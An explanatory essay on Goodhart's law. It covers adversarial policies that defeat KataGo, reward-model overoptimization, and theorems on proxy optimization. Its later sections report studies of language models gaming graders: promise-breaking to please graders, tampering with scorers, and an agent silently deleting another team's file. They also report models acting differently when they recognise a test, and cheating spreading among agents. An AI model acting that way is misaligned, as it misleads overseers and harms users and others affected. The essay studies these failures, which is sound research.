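Suppose 10,000 people would catch a disease if nobody reacted, and that every two cases in the forecast prompt enough caution to prevent one. A model trained on old data forecasts 10,000 cases, and 5,000 occur. If the model is retrained on that outcome and forecasts 5,000, people take less care and 7,500 cases occur. A forecast of 7,500 then leads to 6,250 cases, and with further retraining the forecasts settle at about 6,667, where forecast and outcome agree. But if every case in the forecast prompted enough caution to prevent one, the forecasts would never settle, because a forecast of 10,000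 would lead to no cases and a forecast of zero would lead to 10,000.

A stable forecast isn't necessarily the most useful one. In this example, the accurate forecast of 6,667 leads to 6,667 cases, while the inaccurate forecast of 10,000 leads to only 5,000. If the goal is to keep people healthy and caution has few downsides, the inaccurate forecast is better.

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model can produce data that are much easier to predict. Performative risk is a model's expected loss on the data it produces once deployed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods that look for a stable model end up with the highest performative risk of any model.

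The theory is broader than strategic classification. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that the theory assumes the data shift smoothly as the model changes, without modelling what each person wants. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that the theory can also cover attacks on AI systems, in which an attacker changes the input as little as possible to get a different result.

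### A weak player that beats a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It practised against fixed copies of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to predict their replies. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

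A Go program's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo was much stronger than the best human players, but the trained opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The opponent wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The opponent is otherwise so weak that ordinary amateurs beat it, even though KataGo would easily beat those amateurs.

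People can learn the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

KataGo's developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that such rings rarely appear when the program plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn how to handle them. The school's rule about books worked until parents responded to it, but KataGo never played these positions well. The weakness made little difference until an opponent deliberately steered games towards such positions.

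In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. KataGo could then beat the original opponent, winning all 50 games in one test at just 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further, and it started winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, a program and its opponent took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the other, the researchers built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

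| Defence | Program's visits per move | Games won by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the opponents in the table used some form of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An opponent using it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but the trick worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

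The defences did make some attacks harder. One new opponent, using less than 5% of the computing power of the program that had been through nine rounds of training, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack, but none of their defences stopped an attacker who could keep training.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined a transformer with the usual kind of network, which reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 existing games, so the opponent had no chance to adapt to the new network, which limits what can be learned from the test.

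According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, KataGo itself has since adopted transformers, which make its analysis stronger. Tseng and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that this change alone removes the weakness, although their transformer program was weaker than KataGo.

In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be terrible players and making chaotic moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark fits the earlier research, but it did not come from a test.

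A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. This isn't good evidence of the same weakness, because Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won the second game by carefully protecting that lead.

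### When a random or fixed rule is safer

Game theorists measure how vulnerable a strategy is by its *exploitability*. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, this is how much more an opponent can win with the best reply to that strategy than against perfect play.

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability has zero exploitability, meaning no opponent can beat it on average. Suppose a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 points per game, while random play averages zero. But if the opponent switches to scissors, always playing paper loses 1 point every game. Paper is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the opponent has adapted is below 20%.

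A player can also compromise by playing paper in 10% of games and choosing at random in the rest. This earns 0.025 points per game against the weak opponent and loses at most 0.1 against one who adapts.

Safe play gives up less in games where weak opponents lose through their own mistakes. A poker player who keeps betting on hopeless hands loses money even to someone who isn't trying to exploit the habit. Wang and colleagues note that counterfactual regret minimization, a method that looks for hard-to-exploit strategies, can beat professional poker players. In theory, an idealized form of self-play also leads to an unexploitable strategy, but KataGo's training fell well short of this.

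Randomness helps when opponents exploit predictable choices, but a fixed rule can help when they exploit a willingness to make exceptions. Suppose hackers lock a company's files and demand $100,000, and recovering without paying would cost $300,000. Paying is cheaper in any single attack. But if a reputation for paying attracts five attacks a year and a reputation for refusing attracts only one, always paying costs $500,000 a year and never paying costs $300,000. If the hackers ignored reputation and attacked once a year either way, never paying would cost the company $200,000 a year more than paying.

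## What happens when a language model is optimized too hard against a reward model?

The opponent that beat KataGo succeeded by finding positions that a fixed program misjudged. Training a language model against a fixed measure of quality can unintentionally exploit that measure's mistakes in much the same way. The measure is often a *reward model*, which predicts people's preferences.

To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record their choices. They then fit a model that gives every answer a score r, so that the scores match the choices as closely as possible under this formula:

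probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. This score is the proxy, and the base policy is the default.

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*. The base policy generates n answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The base policy doesn't change, but a larger n applies more optimization pressure to the answers users receive. The KL divergence between the distribution of those answers and the base policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for 4 answers, 1.84 for 16 and 8.0 for 8,192.

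Reinforcement learning instead changes the model so that it writes high-scoring answers straight away. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective, which includes a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

average score − β × KL divergence from the base policy

The policy that maximizes this multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means more optimization pressure.

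### An example with three answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes a base policy that can give only three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% a misleading feature, such as a confident tone. The third answer has the most of this feature. On the base policy's answers, the proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality, so it would look good to anyone who checked it there.

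Best-of-n returns the third answer whenever it appears among the n samples. It returns the second only if all n samples are the second. The expected quality is therefore

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

| Answers sampled (n) | Chance of returning the third answer | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
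| 19 | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 32 | 48% | 0.630 | 0.662 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Sampling more answers helps at first because it makes returning the second answer less likely. With four samples, the chance of returning the second answer is only 6%, so reducing it further gains little, while the chance of returning the third keeps growing. Expected quality falls from n = 5 onwards, which is overoptimization, but it stays above that of a single sample, the default, through n = 18. From n = 19 it is below the default, and it tends to 0.4 as n grows.

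Reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. The expected quality is about 0.86 when β is 0.035 and 0.78 when β is 0.01. When β is below about 0.008, the expected quality is lower than the base policy's 0.743.

This loss comes from one large error on a rare answer, much like the delivery robot's overestimate of the right turn. Equal noise in every score could not cause it. Only about 4% of randomly drawn pairs would include the third answer, so a small set of comparisons could easily miss it.

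### The rise and fall of true quality

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took their place. It labelled the pairs that trained smaller proxy models, and it also judged the optimized answers. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score's change from the base policy closely followed these curves, where a and b are constants fitted to each case:

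best-of-n: d(a − bd)
reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. According to this formula, the optimizer therefore does worse than the base policy once the KL divergence exceeds four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons but found no clear rule for how it changed the curves.

### How much optimization can the data support?

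Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived such a rule. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. Any given prompt makes a share p of the answers suitable. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence, no policy can gain more over the base policy than

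σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K holds even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The best of n normally distributed values is at most about σ√(2 ln n) above average, and picking it requires a KL divergence of roughly ln n.

The limit set by M applies however far the policy moves. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of those suit the prompt. The data contain no information about answers outside the comparisons, so the policy is in effect choosing the best of about 2pM answers.

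Aouad and colleagues also showed how to get close to this limit. Their method ranks a group of √(2M) answers by comparing every pair, then chooses the best suitable one. When K and the amount of data are large, the gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the maximum. Noisy comparisons give the same result but require more data.

The gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. If it is limited by the number of comparisons, M, and is proportional to √(ln M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

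The suggested rule is to increase K in line with ln(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons would justify adding about 2.3 to K, which in best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many answers. The rule doesn't give an exact value for K, partly because p is a simplification that developers can't readily measure.

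A test of the theory used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of answers each, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, 8,192 answers were sampled to find the n that gave the highest average gold score.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peak gains, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(ln M) curve also fit well for the larger proxies (97.0–98.9%) and when random noise changed about a third of the labels (94.7–96.3%). The fit held for both best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights sampled answers.

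The exact formula is less clear. A curve based on ln M without the square root accounted for 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and fit slightly better than √(ln M) with noisy labels. Over this range ln M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, so the two curves look much alike. With exact labels, however, the square root fit the larger proxies better.

These tests measure the height of the peak. They don't show whether the rule for K finds the peak or how far quality falls beyond it, which depends on the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and fully trained policies to future work. Still, the peak rose with more comparisons, which suggests estimation error was an important cause of the lost quality, as it was for the Markowitz portfolio.

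### A model that fell below its starting point

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, and it ended up doing much worse than it had before training. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Their proxy reward was a hand-written formula rather than a learned reward model, and it gave points for citations, legal terms and length but none for correctness.

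They tested the model on 320 yes-or-no legal questions that it hadn't seen in training:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave a yes or no in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points because the model mostly stopped giving a yes or no. The model was prompted to answer on the last line, and each response was limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The proxy rewarded responses longer than the limit, so the model's responses grew until they reached it, often leaving no room for the last line. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid definite answers. A test with a higher limit would help settle this.

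After training, the model answered only about 35 law questions, too few to show whether its accuracy had changed. The size of the loss depends on the scoring. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a missing one counts as zero, the average score fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03. But a user who needed an answer would clearly have been better off with the original model.

Early in the 476-step training run, accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking for the answer first and ending the reward for length well before the token limit. The study used one model and one training run, so the size of the effect could differ with other models or runs.

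A measure designed to detect this problem also failed. It rated how much a response looked like a lawyer's work, based mainly on length, and after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum. A monitor that relies on the same features as the proxy can't detect when the proxy fails.

### Later training stages side with the grader

Reinforcement learning for coding and mathematics often uses an automatic *grader*, such as a set of tests, instead of a model of human preferences. The language model might then learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, its behavior looks exactly like that of a model trying to be helpful.

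Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then worked on coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

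| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents. That version became much more honest only when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty.

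Højmark and colleagues also tested models on choices that don't affect quality, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had just become more responsive to documents in general.

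Training models directly to cheat had a larger effect. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, this raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the trend varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one side. The study measures whose wishes a model follows, so it doesn't show whether the late version was less useful overall than the early one. But it suggests that more reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit of pursuing the grader's approval. Training can't easily correct that habit if it always earns the maximum score.

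### Why cheating rates differ so much

Current agents differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries to reach a goal (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

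| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The individual figures are imprecise; the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But imprecision can't explain a nearly eightyfold difference between the lowest and highest rates. The test doesn't include the models' base policies, so it can't show whether training made any of them worse than its default. A model that sometimes cheats may still do far more useful work than it did before training.

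Optimization pressure is probably not the only cause of cheating. If it were, models with more reinforcement learning should cheat more. Outsiders can't test this directly because developers don't publish comparable figures for how much each model received. But OpenAI's newest models had some of the lowest cheating rates, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It seems unlikely that the newer models had far less reinforcement learning. Better graders, or training that discourages cheating, are more plausible explanations.

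*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also concluded, after testing five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks, that cheating depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, and not just on capability. The models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor can miss cases.

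Models can also respond differently to the same training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two open models that researchers trained on examples of cheating. When asked to look for new ways to cheat, both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still cheated in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

A model's cheating rate can change a great deal without further training. Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks in *Every Model Cheats*. Strict instructions against cheating reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although some instructions increased it in four models.

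Other agents' behaviour also affects whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others.

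Training pressure can't explain these changes, because the models stayed the same. It may still have created the tendency that the instructions suppressed and the examples brought out. The o3 results support this, since they compare stages of one training run rather than models from different companies.

Cheating rates may also be low partly because models recognize that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test, and so wrote the code that the user would prefer. They also note that the evaluator METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Gray Swan found a cheating rate of 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Later training may have reduced the cheating, but the two evaluations used different tasks, so we can't tell from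 their results how much less the newer model cheats, if at all.

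## When does more optimization do harm instead of levelling off?

The reward-model experiments show that true quality can fall while the proxy keeps rising, but they don't show when this must happen. Several theorists have proved results on that question, and their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what is wrong with the proxy.

### When the proxy leaves out something people value

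*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world to raise a proxy. People care about several goods, but the proxy counts only some of them. More of any good is better, every good uses limited resources, and none can fall below its minimum.

They proved that if the robot settles on the best possible proxy score, every good that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Suppose an omitted good were still above its minimum. The robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a good that the proxy counts. The proxy score would rise, so it couldn't already have been the best possible.

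Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true objective is x + y, but only happiness is easy to measure, so it becomes the proxy. Resources limit the two goods to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can fall below zero. If the robot starts with 3 of each and uses up spare resources before it sacrifices any beauty, the results are:

| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True objective |
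|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| No spare resources left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty cut to 2 | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Beauty cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Beauty cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Optimization helps while there are spare resources. After that, each unit of beauty the robot gives up adds less happiness than the one before (0.42, then 0.17, then 0.08). The robot keeps giving up beauty because the proxy assigns it no weight, and the result is well below the starting point.

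The main theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper concerns how bad this can get, and it uses a condition called *compactness*. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without running out of resources or making things arbitrarily bad. The example meets this condition because happiness cannot exceed 4.32, however much beauty the robot sacrifices. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would push it there for a tiny gain in happiness, and the true objective would be about −5.7.

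If compactness holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true objective below any given level, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough. This isn't guaranteed without compactness. Compactness can come from diminishing returns, meaning that the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a good increases. In this case, the theorem also requires value and costs to add up across goods, and costs not to become negligible.

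### Is the harm inevitable?

Neth objects that compactness can hold without harm. If the robot starts with 2 of each good, the true objective is 4 at the start and 4.25 at the end, so full optimization is slightly better than doing nothing. Beauty cannot fall below zero, which prevents a larger loss.

Compactness also excludes many cases where harm occurs, because it requires that things can get worse without limit. Suppose we rescale x + y to run from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better than others. The robot still does the same thing, and starting from 3 of each still ends badly, but compactness no longer holds.

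Neth proposes two alternatives:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state that is best for the true objective, at least one omitted good is above its minimum. Full optimization of the proxy then misses the best result.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted good is above its minimum now, and every affordable state with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. Full optimization then does worse than the default of leaving things alone.

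Minimal Balance holds in the example wherever the robot starts, because the best state has 3.32 of each good, for a total of 6.64. Full optimization falls 2.40 short of that total. Measuring beauty and optimizing the true objective would be worthwhile if doing so reduced the total by less than 2.40. Actual Balance holds if the robot starts with 3 of each good, in which case full optimization lowers the total by 1.75, but not if it starts with 2 of each, in which case the total rises by 0.25.

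Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Under this condition, losing an omitted good completely would leave things worse than they are now, and the earlier theorem shows that full optimization does lose it completely. But people can often judge whether the condition holds. For example, a university department that rewards the number of publications can ask whether many more papers would make up for every paper being insignificant.

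These results describe only where optimization ends, so the department can't use them to decide when to stop. They also depend on goods competing for resources, because a robot has no reason to reduce an omitted good if doing so frees nothing it can use.

### When extreme errors are common

A proxy can include everything people value and still contain random errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error. It shows that the result of optimizing the proxy depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, which describes how quickly larger errors become rarer.

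The normal distribution has a light tail. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, less than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above average are also at least five above it. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, even e^(−x/100). Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed. When it is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, about 53% of the values above 4 are also above 5, and about one draw in 4,800 is above 10. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation practically never produces a value above 10.

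To see why this matters, suppose true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The errors have the same standard deviation and are independent of the true values. Someone picks at random among the options whose proxy score reaches a threshold, so a higher threshold means more optimization pressure. The average true value of the choice is then:

| Minimum proxy score | True value with normal errors | True value with heavy-tailed errors |
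|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |

If errors are normally distributed, a score of 10 usually combines a true value of about 5 with an error of about 5, because a 10 from either source alone is far less likely. If errors are heavy-tailed, a high score usually comes from one enormous error, which gives no information about the true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that if true values had equally heavy tails, a very high score would be equally likely to come almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error.

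In the right-hand column, optimizing past a moderate threshold loses most of the gain, but the average never falls below that of a random choice. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart" because, in the limit, the optimization achieves nothing. Heavy optimization therefore does worse than a default only if the default is better than a random choice.

The same problem undermines the KL penalty in language-model training. Suppose the base policy's proxy scores have the heavy-tailed distribution above. A new policy can raise the average score by 10 if it occasionally gives an answer with a very high score. If those scores are above 100, they must occur in about 7% of answers, and the new policy's KL divergence from the base policy is 0.78. The divergence falls to 0.11 with scores above 1,000 and to 0.014 with scores above 10,000. If the base policy's scores were normally distributed,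 the same increase would require a divergence of at least 50.

Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed proxy with a finite average, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the original policy as close to zero as one likes. If true quality has a light tail, such a small change in policy can hardly affect average quality, however much the proxy score rises. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow.

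They also proved that if true quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit.

Tests on two open reward models found mostly light tails. One model's scores for 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that this model overrated. If a policy used the best example they found in 1% of its answers, its average score would rise by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

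OpenAI's experiments found that optimizing against such models eventually lowered quality, which shouldn't happen if only the tails mattered. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and quality aren't independent. In the three-answer example from the previous section, the overrated answer was the worst of the three. Rewards for passing a set of tests also suggest that tails aren't all that matters. These rewards have a maximum, so they can't have heavy tails, but AI agents still cheat to get them.

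More optimization can stop producing gains even when the proxy's errors average zero at every level of true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy scores options exactly unless their true value is between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. If we select only options that score above 6, these mediocre options outnumber the others by more than a million to one. The average true value of the selected options therefore levels off at about 1, however high the threshold.

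### When the goal takes too much information to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a proxy must convey about what people want before a very capable AI can safely maximize it. Their first baseline is the best policy available without any information about the world or the goal. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably just fall over. The second baseline is a highly capable agent that maximizes a goal unrelated to what people want. This agent could do far more damage because it can rearrange the world. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a chosen threshold between these baselines.

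Their Theorem 1 gives the minimum information that the proxy must contain about the true objective to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ D / a

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. If some outcomes are easier to bring about than others, a is the figure for the easiest. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the result of maximizing an unrelated goal. If every outcome is either safe or unsafe, s is the required chance of a safe result and q is the share of outcomes that are safe, then

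D = s × log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) × log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))

If one outcome in a million is safe and the designer wants at least an even chance of a safe result, D is about 9 bits. If the agent can also attain any given outcome in only one situation in a million, the proxy needs at least 9 million bits. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 9 million choices if those choices were the only source of information.

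The number is so large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose there are a million groups of outcomes, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The proxy must give its highest score to a safe outcome in about half of the groups, which takes about 9 bits per group on average.

Theorem 1 assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the values of the others and of which outcomes are attainable, so an AI that learns how bad it is to flood one town learns nothing about how bad it is to flood the next. People's values clearly aren't like that, and an AI can also learn about them from human writing.

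Marklund and colleagues therefore proved a second version in which outcomes are sorted into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. The formula is the same, except that a is now the chance of attaining the group that is easiest to attain. In the example, if the agent could attain that group in one situation in ten, the minimum would fall from 9 million bits to about 90.

They reply that grouping outcomes may not help. If each policy has one certain result and all outcomes in a group are equally attainable, a group is no easier to attain than a single outcome. But these assumptions exclude broad groups such as "the power grid keeps working as it does now", which cover countless detailed histories and could nearly always be brought about by a capable agent. The theorem shows that catastrophe follows if values are hard enough to generalize, but not whether human values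 are that hard to generalize.

Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is about limited optimization. The agent starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and chooses a new mixture to maximize

λ × average proxy reward − KL divergence from the starting mixture

where λ is the optimization pressure. Suppose there is some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value. Then for any limit on information above zero, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of pressure that together beat the uninformed default.

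Mild optimization helps whenever policies with higher proxy scores tend to have higher true value within the starting mixture, which is why it improved quality in the three-answer example. Theorem 3 doesn't imply that every proxy has a helpful level of optimization, or show how to find it. Together, Theorems 1 and 3 describe a case where doing nothing is harmless, full optimization is catastrophic, and a limited amount is better than either.

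### When maximizing the proxy is still the best choice

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that maximizing an uncertain goal isn't always a mistake. In its example, a robot can move between a left, a middle and a right square. It believes there is a 50.1% chance that people want it on the left and a 49.9% chance that they want it on the right. Each turn on the square people want is worth 1 point.

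Staying on the left for 100 turns earns 50.1 points on average, while moving back and forth earns only 25 because the robot spends half its turns in the middle. Someone who wanted the robot on the right could still accept the rule of pursuing the likelier goal if they didn't know beforehand which goal that would be, because they would have an even chance of getting 100 points instead of a certain 25.

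*All I know is Goodhart*, another of Armstrong's posts, generalizes the argument. Let V be the proxy, U the true objective and W = U − V the error. If every error is exactly as likely as its opposite, W averages zero for every policy. Each policy's expected true value then equals its proxy score, so the policy with the highest score also has the highest expected true value and should do at least as well as the default on average.

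This holds only after correcting the proxy scores for the optimizer's curse.

People still expect maximizing a proxy to do harm, and the post argues that this must be because they know something about what people want. If a nail factory maximizes the number of straight pieces of metal it makes, it will eventually make very few real nails. For someone who wanted twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, the same policy would work even better than the proxy suggests, but nobody wants that.

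*The reverse Goodhart problem* gives a more natural example of a helpful error. Someone who wants to raise average well-being could use the worst-off person's well-being as a proxy. If that rises without limit, the average must too. Commenters on the post reply that most proxies have no such link to the goal and stop tracking it outside familiar conditions, as in the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

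Diminishing returns weaken the case for maximizing. In Armstrong's modified version of the robot example, after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth only 1/(ln n + 1) if that square is the correct one, or 0.30 after ten turns and 0.18 after a hundred. Even if the robot were 90% sure that the left-hand square was correct, after about 3,000 turns there, another would be worth no more on average than a first turn on the right-hand square. The best policy keeps returning to both squares as long as neither has zero probability of being correct.

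Diminishing returns can also make a symmetric error harmful. Suppose the default reliably produces 10 units. The option with the best proxy score is expected to produce 12, but the true amount is equally likely to be 10 more or 10 less. Its average of 12 is higher than the default's 10. But if value grows with the square root of the amount, the default is worth about 3.16, while the other option is worth an average of (√22 + √2)/2, or about 3.05.

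Diminishing returns also explain much of Armstrong's disagreement with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Pursuing only the most likely goal can be sensible if large gains in one good can always make up for losses in another. Otherwise, neglecting a good does more and more harm. Armstrong accepts this and says people needn't worry much about maximizing if the AI takes diminishing returns into account, weighs several possible goals on a common scale, and doesn't treat the correct goal as less likely just because it is complicated. The last condition seems the hardest to ensure.

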